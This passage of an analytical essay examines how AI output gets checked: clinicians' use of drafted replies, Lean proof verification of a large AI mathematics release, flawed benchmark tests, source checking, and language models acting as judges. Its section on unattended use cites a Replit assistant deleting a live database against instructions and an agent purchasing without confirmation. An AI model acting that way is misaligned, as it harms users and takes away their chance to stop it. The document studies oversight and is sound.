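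Reading drafts that nobody uses also takes time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the electronic logs of 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the replies drafted for them. Better instructions to the model had raised the share from 12% to 20%. A professional who reads every draft would read about five for each one used. The system also drafted replies to messages that nobody answered, which added to the reading.

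A larger study found similar problems. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. They compared AI-generated replies with real ones. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies May Increase Primary Care Clinician Editing* (2026) reports that the drafts often lacked clinical context and could add to the editing work. The comparison measures how much text a doctor would have to change, but not how long the editing would take.

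The results are better for longer documents. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, junior doctors edited summaries of hospital stays, some written by physicians and some by a model. The model's summaries were 25% longer but needed over 20% less editing. Senior physicians rated the edited versions equal in overall quality but found somewhat more invented or distorted statements, mostly minor, in those the model had drafted. A hospital that measured only editing time would have missed this difference.

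The effect on total working time is also mixed. The cardiologists who used AMIE estimated that it saved time in 50.5% of cases and caused delays in 18.7%. Consultations with the Spanish assistant took 10.7% longer. Both systems gave doctors more to read while they did a task, whereas delegation in the cost model replaces doing the task from start to finish.

### Three errors and the checks they needed

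In 2025, Deloitte Australia delivered a report to the government that contained apparent AI-generated errors. According to Pan and colleagues, these included references to works that don't exist and an invented quotation from a court. A reviewer who read the report only for its argument could easily have missed them, because an invented reference looks like a real one. To catch them, somebody had to look up each reference and compare the quotation with the judgment, which takes time but no expertise in the subject.

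In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong advice about bereavement discounts. He was the only person who read the advice before he acted on it, and he had asked because he didn't know the rules. The advice needed to be checked against the airline's fare rules before he saw it.

Lawyers have repeatedly submitted court filings that cite cases a language model invented. Looking up each case in a legal database would have exposed the inventions, just as looking up Deloitte's references would have exposed those. The lawyer still has to read the decision and its later history to find out whether a real case supports the claim and whether a higher court has since overruled it.

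### Assisted and unattended use

When a coding assistant suggests a faulty line, the programmer can delete it before anyone runs the program. Rabanser and colleagues think this is why coding assistants have spread widely despite being imperfectly reliable. A customer-service chatbot lacks this safeguard because its answer reaches the customer immediately. The researchers therefore argue that we should require more reliability from systems that are more autonomous. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be good as an assistant but unacceptable when it works unattended.

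The difference is easy to calculate. If a system makes errors at a rate *e* and a reviewer catches a share *d* of them, the share of results that take effect with an error is

*e* × (1 − *d*).

Suppose a firm can accept errors in 2% of results. Without a reviewer, the system's error rate can be at most 2%. It can be as high as 4% if a reviewer catches half of the errors, and 10% if the reviewer catches 80% of them.

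Reviewers may catch a smaller share of errors as the system improves, because people who rarely see an error may stop looking closely. The radiologists in the mammogram study had seen ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one. If a new model lowered the error rate from 10% to 4%, and the reviewer's catch rate fell from 80% to 50% as a result, 2% of results would still be wrong after review, the same as before. The firm can measure the catch rate by occasionally inserting a known error, as the trials did, provided somebody removes it before it does harm.

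People also have to review an agent's action before it happens, and the agent must not be able to skip the review. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. In both cases a person was responsible for the agent but had no chance to stop it. Pan and colleagues recommend that firms specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior employee's, but restrict its permissions as they would an untrusted program's.

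Unattended use can still be the right choice for a system with a fairly high error rate, if its errors are easy to notice and undo. In the cost model, where one result in ten is wrong, checking takes more time than it saves if an error wastes less than 310 minutes. Filing a document in the wrong folder may waste much less time than that, while deleting it may waste far more. The number of tasks also matters, because checking 1,000 results at 20 minutes each takes about 333 hours. A reviewer with only 100 hours would have to spend six minutes on each result or leave most of them unchecked.

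## Checking by tests, proof checkers and other models

A program can check thousands of results in the time a human reviewer needs for a few. The strongest automatic checks apply fixed rules to every step of the work. Weaker checks test only some of what a result should do, or rely on another language model's assessment.

### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs. A program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from what came before, and the check fails if any step is invalid. A proof can also mark a gap with the keyword "sorry" or assume something as an extra axiom. If a proof passes the check and does neither, the formal statement follows from the definitions, whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof.

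On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they cover 372 groups of related results and that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version could contain errors. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI promises more Lean versions in its article *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

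OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch describes in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, consider such revisions normal at the frontier of mathematics. Other results could fail in the same way, such as the manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. That manuscript relies on two other unconfirmed results from the same release. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expects most of the work to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

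Lean catches sign errors because a step that depends on the wrong sign does not follow. It can also be quick. In September, OpenAI's model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that finding the solution took about 88 hours, and formalising and verifying it took 17.

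### Whether the formal statement is the right one

The kernel verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. Small conventions can change the meaning. For natural numbers, the whole numbers from zero upwards, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 because the answer has to be a natural number. Subtracting a number and adding it back can therefore change the result, as 3 − 5 + 5 gives 5 rather than 3. A translator who overlooks this can prove a different theorem from the one in the textbook.

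*数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* (梦晨, 2026), an article in the Chinese outlet QbitAI, mentions an audit of five widely used Lean benchmarks that produced 4,833 findings. These included false statements, statements that were true only because nothing satisfied their conditions, and unreliable axioms, all of which had passed the machine check.

The same article describes a dispute from August 2026. OpenAI had announced a counterexample to the Connes rigidity conjecture, with 37,000 lines of Lean code that the kernel accepted. The counterexample consists of two groups, a kind of algebraic structure, that must satisfy two technical conditions. A day later, J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas replied that one of the groups satisfies neither. He suggested that the code may define one condition differently from the textbooks, may prove it for only part of the group, or may describe a different group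 from the one in the accompanying text. He also wrote his objections in Lean, and they compiled too. If both pieces of code are sound, they must be about different objects, and a mathematician has to read the definitions to determine which of them the conjecture is about, because Lean can't be used to determine that.

The written proof can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not match the argument in OpenAI's paper. Hansen still thinks the code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. So the theorem may be true while the paper, which other mathematicians will read and build on, contains mistakes that the Lean check did not cover.

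Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. They rank this task as harder than the halting problem, a classic example of a question that no program can answer in all cases. Their theorem covers all possible texts, so it doesn't estimate how often translations of actual papers go wrong. Their result also matters less when people only need to know whether a particular theorem is true, because they can ignore the written proof and check the formal statement.

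The formal statement can be short. One manuscript in the October release has 199 pages and concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues point out that its formal statement has nine lines and uses the definition of the function from Lean's shared library. A specialist can compare nine lines with the original problem in an afternoon. As of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the release match the original problems. It is safest for someone other than the model to settle the formal statement before the model starts work. The research organisation Epoch AI relies on correct formal statements in a benchmark of open problems posed by Paul Erdős, because grading written proofs would take too much labour.

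### Software tests

A software test runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the output with an expected value. Passing shows only that the program works on those inputs. Suppose a model writes a function to identify leap years, and the tests use 2023, 2024 and 2028. A function that only checks whether the year is divisible by four will pass, but it will wrongly identify 2100 as a leap year.

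Tests can also reject correct work. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models repair faults in real programs. OpenAI examined 138 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. The share is probably lower in the rest of the benchmark, but the 138 problems make up 27.6% of it, so at least 16% of all the problems have flawed tests. If a model fails 20% of the problems, flawed tests could account for most of its failures.

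In another audit in 2026, OpenAI judged that about 30% of the public tasks were broken in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind. These benchmarks are among the most closely studied tests in the field, while a firm's own tests may never have had an audit.

Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks because of such errors. If the database state recorded as correct is wrong, an agent that does everything right fails every time, so grading errors can make agents look more consistent than they are. Comparing databases also fails to detect when an agent changes a booking without verifying the customer's identity, because the database ends up in the same state as if the agent had checked first.

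Many coding agents write tests for their own code. These tests catch slips, such as a misspelt variable, but not misunderstandings. If an agent reads the date 03/04 as 4 March when the customer meant 3 April, it will probably write a test that expects 4 March, and the code will pass.

### Checking sources

An automatic source check has to establish whether the cited document exists and whether it supports the claim. A program can check that the document exists by looking up its title or case number in a database. This takes little computation and is nearly as strict as a proof checker, provided the database is complete. Such a lookup would have exposed the invented references in Deloitte's report, but not the legal tool's false claim that Missouri's camping ban was still in force, because the tool linked to a real decision.

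It is harder to check whether a cited source supports a claim. The usual method splits an answer into single claims, retrieves the document cited for each, and asks a language model whether the text supports the claim. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, found that GPT-4's verdicts on medical sources agreed with those of a panel of doctors 88% of the time. The remaining 12% is GPT-4's error rate only if the doctors were always right, and newer models may do better.

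Suppose an automatic checker has an error rate of 12% on both supported and unsupported claims, and a briefing has 100 cited claims, ten of them unsupported. The checker will flag about nine of the ten unsupported claims, along with about 11 of the 90 supported ones. A person who reads the sources for only the 20 flagged claims does a fifth of the reading but misses about one unsupported claim. That may be acceptable for an internal briefing but too risky for a court filing. Even a checker that made no errors would show only that the source supports the claim, and the source may itself be wrong or out of date.

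### Another model as judge

When no proof, test or source is available to check a result, developers often ask a language model to judge it. The same kind of process then produces both the result and the judgment. In the simplest version, a model reviews its own work, which makes sense only if it applies the same standard when producing work as when reviewing it.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this with ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model produced something meant to have a stated property, then judged whether its output had that property. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the correct answer, then answered it. In another, Gemini 2.5 listed attributes of the six-yard line in a football stadium, then rejected the list. The tests covered 491 concepts,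 and none required anyone to know the right answer.

The score corrects for agreement by chance:

*C*<sub>adj</sub> = (*C* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

Here *C* is the share of cases in which the model's two outputs agree, and *p* is the share expected by chance. If *p* is 50%, agreement in 80% of cases gives a score of 0.6. On the six tests that asked for examples, attributes or properties, the average scores ranged from 0.60 to 0.91. A pipeline in which a model revises its own drafts will therefore sometimes change work that already met the instructions.

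A model's agreement with itself can be a poor reason to prefer it. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that more consistent models were more likely to repeat medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed, even after allowing for the models' medical knowledge, as measured by a benchmark. A consistency score higher by 0.1 went with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

The result comes from only ten models, so it is weak evidence for a general law. The relationship appeared only when comparing models with each other; a model's consistency on a particular concept did not predict its mistakes on that concept. The association also became much weaker without one test, which measures whether a model gives an answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorses it. A model that tends to answer "yes" would look consistent on many such tests, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not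 fully separated this tendency from consistent use of a concept. Either way, a model's approval of its own answer is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

Using a different model as judge avoids a model's bias toward its own answers, but the two models still have similar training. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite several studies, including *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025), which found that leading models often make the same mistakes and reach them by similar reasoning.

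Models used as judges can also reject correct work. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the headline results in OpenAI's release. The model called it a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit, according to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки*. This verdict doesn't show that the result is wrong, because a model that can't follow a long proof may judge it mainly by how surprising the claim is, and correct solutions to famous problems are surprising too.

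### When two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose each of two checkers misses 20% of errors. If their misses are independent, both overlook 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they overlook the same errors, the pair still misses 20% and the second checker adds nothing. For cases in between, let *m* be the share that each misses and *ρ* the correlation between their misses:

P(both miss) = *m*<sup>2</sup> + *ρ* · *m*(1 − *m*)

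A correlation of 0.5 gives 12%, so the second checker achieves only half of the improvement that independence would bring.

A firm can estimate how often two checkers miss the same errors by planting 100 known errors and counting how many both miss. If each checker misses 20, about four missed by both would suggest that they fail independently, and about 20 would mean that one of them is redundant. The firm should also count false alarms, because a second checker adds more of them. If each checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct results, two independent ones together reject nearly 10%.

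Replacing one language model with another may do little to reduce the overlap in errors, but a check that doesn't use a language model should do more. For example, if a model extracts the amounts from an invoice, a few lines of ordinary code can add them up and compare the sum with the printed total. This code doesn't share any model's tendencies to misread text.

### Tasks that can run without a reviewer

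Strong checks matter most when a model is usually wrong. Suppose a model answers 4,000 problems and gets 372 right, roughly the proportion for which OpenAI published results, and a check accepts every correct answer but also some of the 3,628 wrong ones.

| Wrong answers the check misses | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 726 | 66% |
| 4% | 145 | 28% |
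| 1% | 36 | 9% |
| None | 0 | 0% |

With a single judge that misses 20% of errors, two thirds of the accepted answers are wrong. With two fully independent judges, more than a quarter are still wrong. With a complete check, the same model produces 372 correct answers, and its failures waste only computing time.

A task is therefore suitable for unattended use when its check is quick and easy to run, complete, and independent of the model. The check must be quick and easy because it has to run on every result before that result takes effect. To be complete, it must cover everything the user needs, which a proof of a carefully chosen statement does and a test on a handful of leap years doesn't. It must be independent so that the model's misunderstanding doesn't also determine what counts as correct. Drawing up a school timetable meets all three conditions if the school has written down every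 constraint, since a short program can confirm that no teacher is in two rooms at once. Summarising the meeting where the staff agreed on those constraints meets none of the three conditions.
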